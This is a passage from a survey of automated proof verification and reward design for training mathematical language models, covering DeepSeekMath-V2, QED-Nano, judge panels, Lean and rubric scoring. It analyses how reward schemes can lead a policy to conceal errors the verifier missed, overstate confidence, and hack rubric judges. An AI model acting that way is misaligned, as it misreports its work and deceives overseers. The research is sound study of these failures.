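Kong and colleagues found some improvement in the verdicts too. On 94 held-out proofs, a 35-billion-parameter verifier rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones. When they also rewarded its reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The difference is only a handful of proofs, so it is weak evidence. Unlike DeepSeek's, their meta-verifier compared each analysis with an expert's account of the errors, so it could mark the analysis down for missing one.

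DeepSeek's meta-verifier catches invented errors but not missed ones, because it is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof is obviously wrong. This does little harm when an expert has scored the proof, since a verifier that misses a fatal error gives too high a score and loses reward through R_score. It becomes a problem when there is no expert score.

### Rewarding an honest assessment

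The next step was to train a policy to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. Shao and colleagues noticed that when the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z), with R_Z = R_score(s', s) · R_meta.

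Here R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s' is the score the policy gives its own proof, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for that self-assessment. If the format and meta-verification scores are both 1, a flawed proof that the verifier scores 0 earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.24 when the policy says it is flawed, and 0 when the policy says it is correct. A correct proof that the policy also says is correct earns 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.

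| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

This encourages the policy to look for errors and fix them before it answers, and to admit the ones it can't fix. But honesty is measured by agreement with the verifier. The last row of the table includes the case where the policy notices a fatal error that the verifier missed. The policy then earns 0.76 if it admits the error and 1 if it doesn't.

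The formula also slightly rewards overconfidence, because a claim that the proof is correct passes the meta-verifier automatically, while an admitted flaw has to be real. Suppose the policy estimates a 40% chance that the verifier will score its proof 1 and a 60% chance of 0, and that if the proof is flawed, it has an even chance of naming a real flaw. Claiming correctness then adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 to its expected reward, while admitting a flaw adds 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.072. The policy therefore gets a higher expected reward for claiming that the proof is correct, even though by its own estimate the proof is probably wrong.

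A policy may not need the self-assessment term to write good proofs. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained one of their Nemotron models with a reward largely copied from DeepSeek's, but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. Their system, which relies on a separate panel of verifiers, still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

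### Labelling proofs without experts

As the policy improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs training on these new mistakes. Experts take longer and longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to work from, and realised that checking a reported error is easier than finding one. They then automated the whole process:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
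2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported problem survives the checks, the proof gets the label 1.
5. In any other case, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2, and five analyses score a proof 1 while three score it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms two of those three, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the proof is discarded or is sent to an expert. If it confirms none, the label is 1.

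In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure, even though much depends on that agreement. *ProofVerifier* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, training on a large set of human-audited labels to avoid the cost of having experts annotate everything.

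### Contest results

For hard problems, the trained system started with 64 candidate proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It stopped after 16 rounds, or as soon as a proof passed all 64 checks. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that this could cost $3,000 per problem.

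Some of the published results depend on the system's own verifier, and these are much weaker evidence than the ones that experts graded.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, 6 problems | 5 solved (83.3% of points) | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | 4 solved, 1 partly (73.8%) | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest, 12 problems | 11 solved, 1 with minor errors (118 of 120 points) | Experts |
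| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half, 30 problems | 61.9% | Experts |
| 91 in-house contest problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Scores rose with repeated self-correction | Its own verifier |

The best human score on that Putnam paper was 90. All the proofs of problems that the experts marked as fully solved had passed the verifier's 64 checks, and on the other problems the policy usually identified real errors in its own work. This is encouraging evidence about the verifier, but it comes from only 24 contest problems.

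Other systems have since overtaken these results. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a general-purpose DeepSeek model matched the IMO 2025 score within weeks, with 35 points out of 42. In February 2026, Dang and colleagues reported 87.6% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $9 per problem, although human graders marked only their runs with earlier models. At IMO 2026, the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect score by an AI model (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Huawei also announced full marks (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Nvidia's system, which did not use the self-assessment reward, got 30 points from the official graders, one more than it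 needed for gold.

### A small model and a marking scheme

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters and needed experts at several stages. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a fixed grader that follows a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems. Each scheme divides seven points among the intermediate results of a proof, lists claims that earn nothing, and specifies when to deduct points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, marks the proofs written by the model being trained. Because an incomplete proof can earn a few points, the model can learn from problems it doesn't yet solve.

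Qu and colleagues tested candidate graders on two collections. One consisted of 438 solutions to 22 contest problems that people had marked. The other had four solutions to each of 60 training problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the reference. They compared graders by what they call the advantage,

A_ij = r_ij − r̄_i,

where r_ij is the mark for solution j to problem i and r̄_i is the average mark for that problem. A grader's error is the average absolute difference between its advantages and those of the reference marks. A grader that gives every solution two points too many has an error of zero, which is appropriate here, since the training algorithm only compares attempts at the same problem.

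They tried five sets of instructions with GPT-OSS-20B on the human-marked solutions. Its error ranged from 1.57 points to 1.21 for the strictest set, which told it to follow the marking scheme. On the training problems, its error was 1.19, compared with 1.16 for a version six times larger, so they kept the smaller model for its speed. Also showing it a reference proof raised the error to 1.26.

An average error of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale can easily reverse the order of two proofs whose true marks are a point apart. As with MemReward's predictions, systematic errors matter more than random ones. The test on training problems can't detect systematic errors that the grader shares with Gemini, because it treats Gemini's marks as correct.

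The policy first learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it benefited indirectly from DeepSeek's expert labels. It was then trained by reinforcement learning against the grader. Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs for the two proof benchmarks in this table, while IMO-AnswerBench has final answers that can be checked.

| | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
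| Original 4B model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With about 2 million tokens per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |

Reinforcement learning added almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench but over 11 points on ProofBench. The grading schemes used in training followed the format of ProofBench's, so part of that gain may come from the policy learning what such schemes reward. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the policy also gained 10 points on questions with checkable answers.

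An experienced member of the team re-marked a sample of the proofs, agreed with Gemini on most of them, and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. However, the evaluator cut one proof's mark from 7 to 0. That proof, for a geometry problem from IMO 2025, used the letter D for both a point and a constant, confused the constant with its square, and skipped long calculations. Another geometry proof was so laborious that the evaluator gave up checking it and wrote, "I will simply trust the LLM judge that it is correct." The human evaluation counts that proof as a 7, although no human had verified it.

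### Errors that a verifier cannot teach itself to find

QED-Nano's grader stays the same throughout training, while DeepSeek's verifier improves, but only by learning from errors it already finds some of the time. If each analysis has an independent chance q of finding the error in a proof, the chance that all n analyses miss it is (1 − q)^n. With 64 analyses, the chance of missing the error is about 1 in 850 if q is 10%, 53% if q is 1%, and still 100% if q is zero.

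Automatic labelling can therefore produce a label from an error that the verifier finds only occasionally, and training on such labels can make the verifier find such errors routinely. But a proof gets the label 1 if the verifier never detects its error. Training then teaches the verifier to accept that error and rewards the policy for making it. The same happens when the verifier reports a real error but the meta-verifier keeps rejecting the report. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new proofs are wrong, and the verifier never detects the errors in 2% of those. Even if every other proof is labelled correctly, 18 wrong proofs are labelled 1 along with the 100 correct ones, so about 15% of the proofs labelled 1 are wrong. Sending doubtful cases to experts doesn't solve this, because a proof in which the verifier finds no problem isn't flagged as doubtful.

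Moshkov and colleagues found good evidence of such blind spots when they examined 25 proofs that had passed all 16 of their system's checks. A jury of three models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave 23 of the proofs full marks, one 6 out of 7 and one 0. The proof that got 0 relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Eight further checks by a third Nemotron model had also found nothing wrong with it.

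Using different models as judges helped in that case, but it isn't always enough. At IMO 2026, the system's own verifiers and the same outside jury both put its score at about 32, two points above the official result. The whole difference came from two problems on which both overrated proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

Through repeated revision, the policy can also fix every problem the grader flags and still end up with a wrong proof. Dang and colleagues call this a "cognitive well". They cite a test of an earlier system whose grader had given solutions to 28 out of 30 problems a perfect mark five times in a row, although most of those solutions were completely wrong. In a case they examined themselves, the accepted solution contained an explicit statement that it was incomplete.

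One system tries to get around the model's blind spots by extracting the doubtful claims from a proof and giving each one to fresh copies of the model, which don't see the rest of the argument. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to prove its negation, much as a critic in a debate tries to show that an answer is wrong. A successful proof of the negation can expose an error that rereading would miss. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% on the advanced problems with this step and 34.3% without it, even when the version without it had a generous computing budget. But the same model still grades the proof of the negation, so its blind spots can affect that grade too.

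*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier of ordinary written proofs on labels that come partly from formal proofs in Lean. A written proof counts as correct if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match it. The verifier's errors about whether a step follows don't affect Lean's check, but the reviewing model may overlook a mismatch between the two versions.

None of these checks would reveal a mistake in the marking standard. QED-Nano's evaluator thought that the scheme for one IMO problem gave a point for a trivial restatement. A grader that applied the scheme perfectly would award that point every time. A verifier could also follow DeepSeek's rules exactly and still mark down a sound research proof for citing a known theorem.

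## How far automated proof grades can be trusted

Tests of automated proof graders use experts' marks as the ground truth, so the experts' mistakes limit what a test can show. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often experts disagree. Its 13 judges, who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 5,062 machine-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs received marks from two judges, who agreed in 90.4% of cases. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which puts p at about 5%.

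The true error rate may be higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so an error that both judges overlooked would not show up as a disagreement. Judges could also decline to mark a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, so the 5% applies only to proofs they felt able to mark. They flagged fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain. For most of the project they also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, although their rate of agreement with o4-mini did not change significantly after they began seeing the list.

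Experts agree less about a proof's reasoning than about its end result. In a check on 18 research-level questions for *IMProofBench* (2025), graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked five models' answers to 11 graduate problems in graph theory. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. Length added to the difficulty, because the experts had trouble finding the main argument in one model's answers, which averaged almost 4,000 words, compared with 243 for GPT-5.

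### Lenient and harsh graders

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as graders, on 292 proofs of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 89.3% of the proofs, or 90.8% when they took the majority verdict of five runs, and they concluded that models judge proofs about as well as people do. Other models were much worse. GPT-4.1 graded 61.4% correctly, less than the 64% it would have got by rejecting every proof. Three of the four models that graded both their own and others' proofs were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3 correctly graded 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by each of the other three.

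Most of these problems came from high-school contests. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead used 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A mark of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, and 67.7% of the proofs passed. Seven models then graded the same proofs, and the table shows the results for three of these models. The last column, and the last two models' rates for rejecting correct proofs, were calculated from the published figures.

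| Grader | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', but partly because its errors cancel out. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would reject 83 correct ones and accept 128 wrong ones, so its pass rate would be less than five percentage points too high even though 21% of its verdicts would be wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate is slightly further from the experts', but 18% of its verdicts are wrong. Even GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the wrong proofs, which is more worrying for a developer who wants to reward only correct ones. If only a tenth of the proofs were correct, nearly four-fifths of those it accepted would be wrong.

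The direction of these graders' errors depends on the subject, so a constant correction wouldn't fix them. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low, apparently because it penalised proofs for leaving out standard steps that the experts didn't require.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. The correlation between its marks and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. They concluded that better instructions would achieve little, but this is too strong, because the experts had marked only by the more permissive scheme. A grader that followed the stricter scheme perfectly might well have agreed with them less.

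### One grader, several prompts

Much of the other evidence comes from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems, with experts' marks out of seven. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) published the collection and grouped the marks into four categories of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini Deep Think, which had reached the gold-medal standard at IMO 2025, graded only 50% of IMO proofs correctly. If that refers to the four categories, as seems likely, guessing would get about 25%.

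Luong and colleagues also built a grader for IMO-ProofBench that reads a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its marks have a correlation of 0.93 with human marks, though Dang and colleagues warn that it can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. The correlation could also be high even if the grader were uniformly too generous. Luong and colleagues relied on expert grading for their main results.

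Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as graders on IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections. They gave the graders no reference solutions and counted only proofs with full marks as correct. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models lagged mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. They also changed their verdict more often when asked about the same proof three times.

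The grading prompt made a large difference. A prompt that required strict step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 percentage points, because the model rejected so many correct proofs. Small models given a more open-ended prompt often repeated a proof's bad reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap with their own argument and credited the proof for it. One of Naik and colleagues' remedies uses this gap-filling by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed repairs.

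An automated search for better instructions produced 12 prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. On 140 wrong proofs, the model found the right error with at least one prompt in 137 cases, and with the best single prompt in 108. It could therefore find far more errors than it usually reported, though another model had identified the errors in these proofs and the researchers checked only 15 of them by hand. Some of the prompts also made GPT-OSS-120B reject many correct proofs, 37.3% of them with one prompt, so rejecting every proof that failed under any prompt would discard too many correct ones.

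The final system therefore makes 12 calls to the model, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one of the collections not used to choose the prompts, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Its three verdicts on a proof agreed 92.0% of the time, up from 76.8%. Prompt ensembles reduce random variation and bring out abilities the model already has, but they don't help with errors it can't recognise under any prompt.

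### What a panel adds

Grading with several different models might help catch such errors, provided that the models don't all miss the same ones. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong proofs. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong proof with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. At least two accept it with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

Now suppose 10% of wrong proofs fool all three judges. Each judge still accepts 20% overall, so it must accept one in nine of the remaining wrong proofs. If the judges' errors on those are independent, requiring all three to accept still passes 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or 10.1%, of wrong proofs.

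| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted, independent errors | Wrong proofs accepted, 10% fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Testing the judges one at a time can't distinguish the two cases, and adding more judges that miss the same errors would never bring the figure below 10%. Requiring unanimity also rejects more correct proofs. If each judge independently accepts 90% of correct proofs, the three will unanimously accept only 73%.

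*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) provides data on a real panel of three models: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Each model graded all of IMO-GradingBench with a reference solution to each problem, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. Individually, they passed about 18%, 10% and 28% of the 659 proofs that experts had failed. Multiplying those rates gives the share of these proofs that all three would pass if their errors were independent.

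| Rule | Failed proofs accepted | Expected if errors were independent | Passing proofs rejected, of 341 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three | 107 | 56 | 30 |
| All three | 45 | 3 | 76 |

Requiring unanimity made acceptances more reliable. The experts had passed 85.5% of the proofs the panel accepted unanimously, compared with 74.4% of those accepted by a majority. But the panel also unanimously accepted 45 proofs that the experts had failed, about 14 times as many as expected if the judges' errors were independent. Some of these were near misses. The experts had given 32 of them a 4 or 5, marks the judges could not give because their instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 and 7. When GPT-5.5 re-marked 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier marks, it agreed with the experts on 15 and with the panel on 10. Even so, the 13 proofs with lower marks are four times the total expected from independent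 errors.

Part of the panel's benefit came from grading each proof more than once. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts 85.1% of the time on average. Requiring three of its own runs to pass a proof raised agreement to 88.8%, close to the 90.2% that the three different models averaged under the same rule.

Grayzel also found that GPT-OSS-120B did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 200 proofs, at about a hundredth of the cost. The reference solutions may have helped the cheaper models catch up, as Grayzel suggests, since Naik and colleagues found a gap without them, but Dekoninck and colleagues saw only small and inconsistent changes when they gave graders a reference solution. Choosing a fixed panel of judges based on such results would still be risky, because on another collection of contest proofs Gemma went from the worst of the three judges to the best,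 and DeepSeek from best to worst.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors on a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

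k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli found φ = 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, votes. However many such judges one adds, the total can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and on 51 pairs all nine were wrong. The judges assessed sentence pairs rather than proofs, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be differences of interpretation. Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective votes, when judges chose the better of two answers, so ambiguous sentences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

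One response is to check further when judges agree in the kinds of cases where they tend to err together. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for factual claims by checking high-risk acceptances against evidence. For proofs, the most reliable further check is formal verification.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean checks a proof without relying on anyone's judgement of the argument. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. A proof that passes is correct, whatever produced it. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which shows whether the proof assumes something extra or has a gap marked with the placeholder "sorry".

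People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this when formalising a claim about differences may get a valid proof of a different claim. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion from them. To rule out such mistakes, a specialist has to read the statement and every unfamiliar definition it uses, but not the proof. This saves a lot of work when the proof is long, though research topics with many new definitions still leave much to read.

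Lean certifies only the formal theorem, so any accompanying prose needs a separate check. An article about the theorem may contain a different argument, including a false lemma that the formal proof never uses. Readers can still trust the theorem in that case, but they need to check the lemma before reusing it. The same applies to any of the October manuscripts that came with a Lean proof.

### Rewarding answers that Lean has proved

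*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) uses Lean to make majority voting a safer source of reward. The policy answers a question eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A model translates the question and the candidate into a Lean statement, and a prover tries to prove it. If the prover succeeds, every attempt with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The method needs no answer key and has to check only one answer per question in Lean.

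A failed proof doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the search for a proof may have failed instead. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the danger of reinforcing a common mistake, while giving every attempt the same reward would teach the policy nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the minority answers with each other. If a share α of the attempts gave the majority answer, the rewards are

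- α(z − z̄) + cα² for a minority attempt,
- −cα + cα² for a majority attempt.

Here z is the share of the other minority attempts that gave the same answer, z̄ is the average of z over the minority, and c is 0.01. The rewards for a question always add up to zero.

Suppose five attempts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, and Lean proves none of these answers. Then α is 0.625, and the rewards are about −0.002 for each 12, +0.11 for each 15 and −0.20 for the 9. The policy therefore moves towards 15, the second most common answer, although nothing shows that it is correct. The 9 also receives a far larger penalty than each 12, even though 12 is unproved too.

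This worked better than the alternatives Chen and colleagues tried. They trained three small models on 7,500 competition problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general abilities.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean, or the majority if unproved | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
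| Lean, or zero if unproved | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training on the answer key overall, but on the 2024 AIME, the largest model scored 13.8% with JURY-RL and 18.3% with the answer key.

The experiment also shows how often the Lean pipeline approves wrong answers when nobody checks the formal statements. Of the answers it approved, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's errors to the steps before the proof, such as translating the question. Lean checked the proofs correctly, but some of them proved the wrong statement. The questions were competition problems with short answers, and research statements are usually harder to translate.

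JURY-RL also works only on problems where separate attempts can agree on an answer, so its voting can't show which of several different proofs is right. Like grading against an answer key, it rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### Splitting a proof into parts

Barkallah and colleagues propose pseudo-formalisation for proofs that nobody has translated into Lean. It borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion, the argument connecting them and the earlier results it uses. The model then checks each module separately, taking those earlier results as given. In another call, it judges which of the reported problems are serious. The whole process can run several times, and a proof then passes only if every run accepts it.

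One example is an attempted solution to a problem from IMO 2024. An early result in the proof shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. The proof of a later lemma wrongly assumes this means that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. A grader can easily miss this mismatch in a long proof, but it is much easier to see when the earlier result and the lemma's argument appear side by side.

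On 200 contest proofs, pseudo-formalisation found roughly 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, about as many as a model reading the whole proof, and raised 28% fewer false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues then collected 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed errors. Pseudo-formalisation found more of the 109 known errors than the model reading the whole proof, but both missed roughly 40% after eight runs. These tests used GPT-5.4 mini, so a stronger model would probably find more.

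The hardest test used GPT-5.5 on AI-written solutions from the second round of First Proof. In a single run, pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors referees had identified, while the ordinary grader found 54%. About 77% of the problems pseudo-formalisation reported were real, much the same as for the ordinary grader.

Unlike Lean, this method doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. A model still decides whether each argument works, and it may miss the same error in a short module as in a long proof. It may also silently repair a gap while rewriting the proof, and then check a better proof than the one it was given. Barkallah and colleagues let the model compare the two versions and correct any differences, but that comparison also relies on the model's judgement.

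The First Proof test is also small and leaves out the disputed cases. Barkallah and colleagues started with 39 solutions, dropped those from one system because it made too many errors, and kept only solutions that the referees unanimously judged either essentially flawless or in need of major revision. That left 16, only three of them correct. The results therefore give little evidence of how often the method would reject a correct research proof, or how it would do on proofs that experts disagree about.

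## Scoring open-ended answers

A single fault rarely ruins an open-ended answer the way an invalid step ruins a proof, so a person or an automated system has to decide how much each fault matters. The main scoring designs differ in how much of that decision a person makes in advance for each question.

### Comparing with a reference answer

In the design that requires the most human work, an expert writes a good reference answer to every question. A judge reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then scores the policy's answer from 1 to 10. The developer rescales this score to a reward between 0 and 1.

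*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without reference answers for the judge, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The policy was trained on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. It scored 31.7% when the judge had reference answers during training and 23.9% when the judge had none.

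A reference answer lets a weak judge notice errors it couldn't find alone. But, as with proofs, the judge may mark down an equally sound answer that differs from the reference, or miss a false claim about something the reference doesn't mention. Some references also contain very little detail. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and requests reasons and examples. The reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol, so the judge can't use it to check the reasons.

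### Marking against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. The judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If c_j is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

Suppose the question is how a hospital can reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that deliver drugs into large veins.

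| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends hand washing before anyone inserts or handles a line | 5 | Yes |
| Recommends removing lines that patients no longer need | 5 | Yes |
| Recommends cleaning the skin with a suitable antiseptic | 4 | Yes |
| Explains how to track the infection rate | 3 | No |
| Proposes training for staff | 3 | Yes |

The answer scores 17/20, or 0.85. It also recommends replacing every line every three days as a precaution. This is bad advice, because routine replacement doesn't prevent infections and exposes patients to the risks of another insertion. No criterion covers this, so it doesn't lower the score. An answer that leaves out both the bad advice and the staff training scores 14/20, or 0.70, so training a model on these scores would favour the more dangerous answer.

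The rubric's author could add a criterion, with a weight of 5, that the answer must not recommend routine replacement. The dangerous answer would then score 17/25, or 0.68, and the safer one 19/25, or 0.76. But this only works if the author foresees the mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can be misleading, overconfident or subtly false. They had a model classify nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that reward an answer for including something. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics did include common pitfalls, but removing these made no difference to the trained policy's score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes mattered.

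Adding up the criteria also lets an answer that misses a critical criterion make up the points on easier ones, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines. In the hospital example, an answer that omits hand washing but meets the other four original criteria gets 0.75. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the answer meets every criterion in the group.

Writing rubrics takes experts a long time, so developers often have a model write them. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward on the same HealthBench questions.

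| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge with general instructions | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

In the rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, which generally worked better in the experiments than adding up marks for each criterion. The model's rubrics were about as useful as the physicians', but only when the model could draw on a reference answer. The comparison favours rubrics somewhat, because HealthBench marks answers with rubrics.

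*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) also reports encouraging results for rubrics written by models. It compared how different rubrics ranked the same AI-written clinical notes, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The median was 0.42 to 0.46 between a model's rubric and a clinician's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics order 70% of pairs of notes the same way, so matching the agreement between clinicians is a low standard.

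A model may also copy a mistake from the question into the rubric. The boric acid question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". Its rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, and an answer that only pointed out that immulcifiers don't exist would not meet that criterion.

### Longer answers with more errors

A policy trained on rubric scores can exploit both the judge's mistakes and the gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by having three frontier models re-mark the answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. It stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate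 judge.

Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely touched on the right topic. Fan and Yoon (2026) report in *MetaRubric* that judges can still give credit for a criterion when the required information is no longer in the answer.

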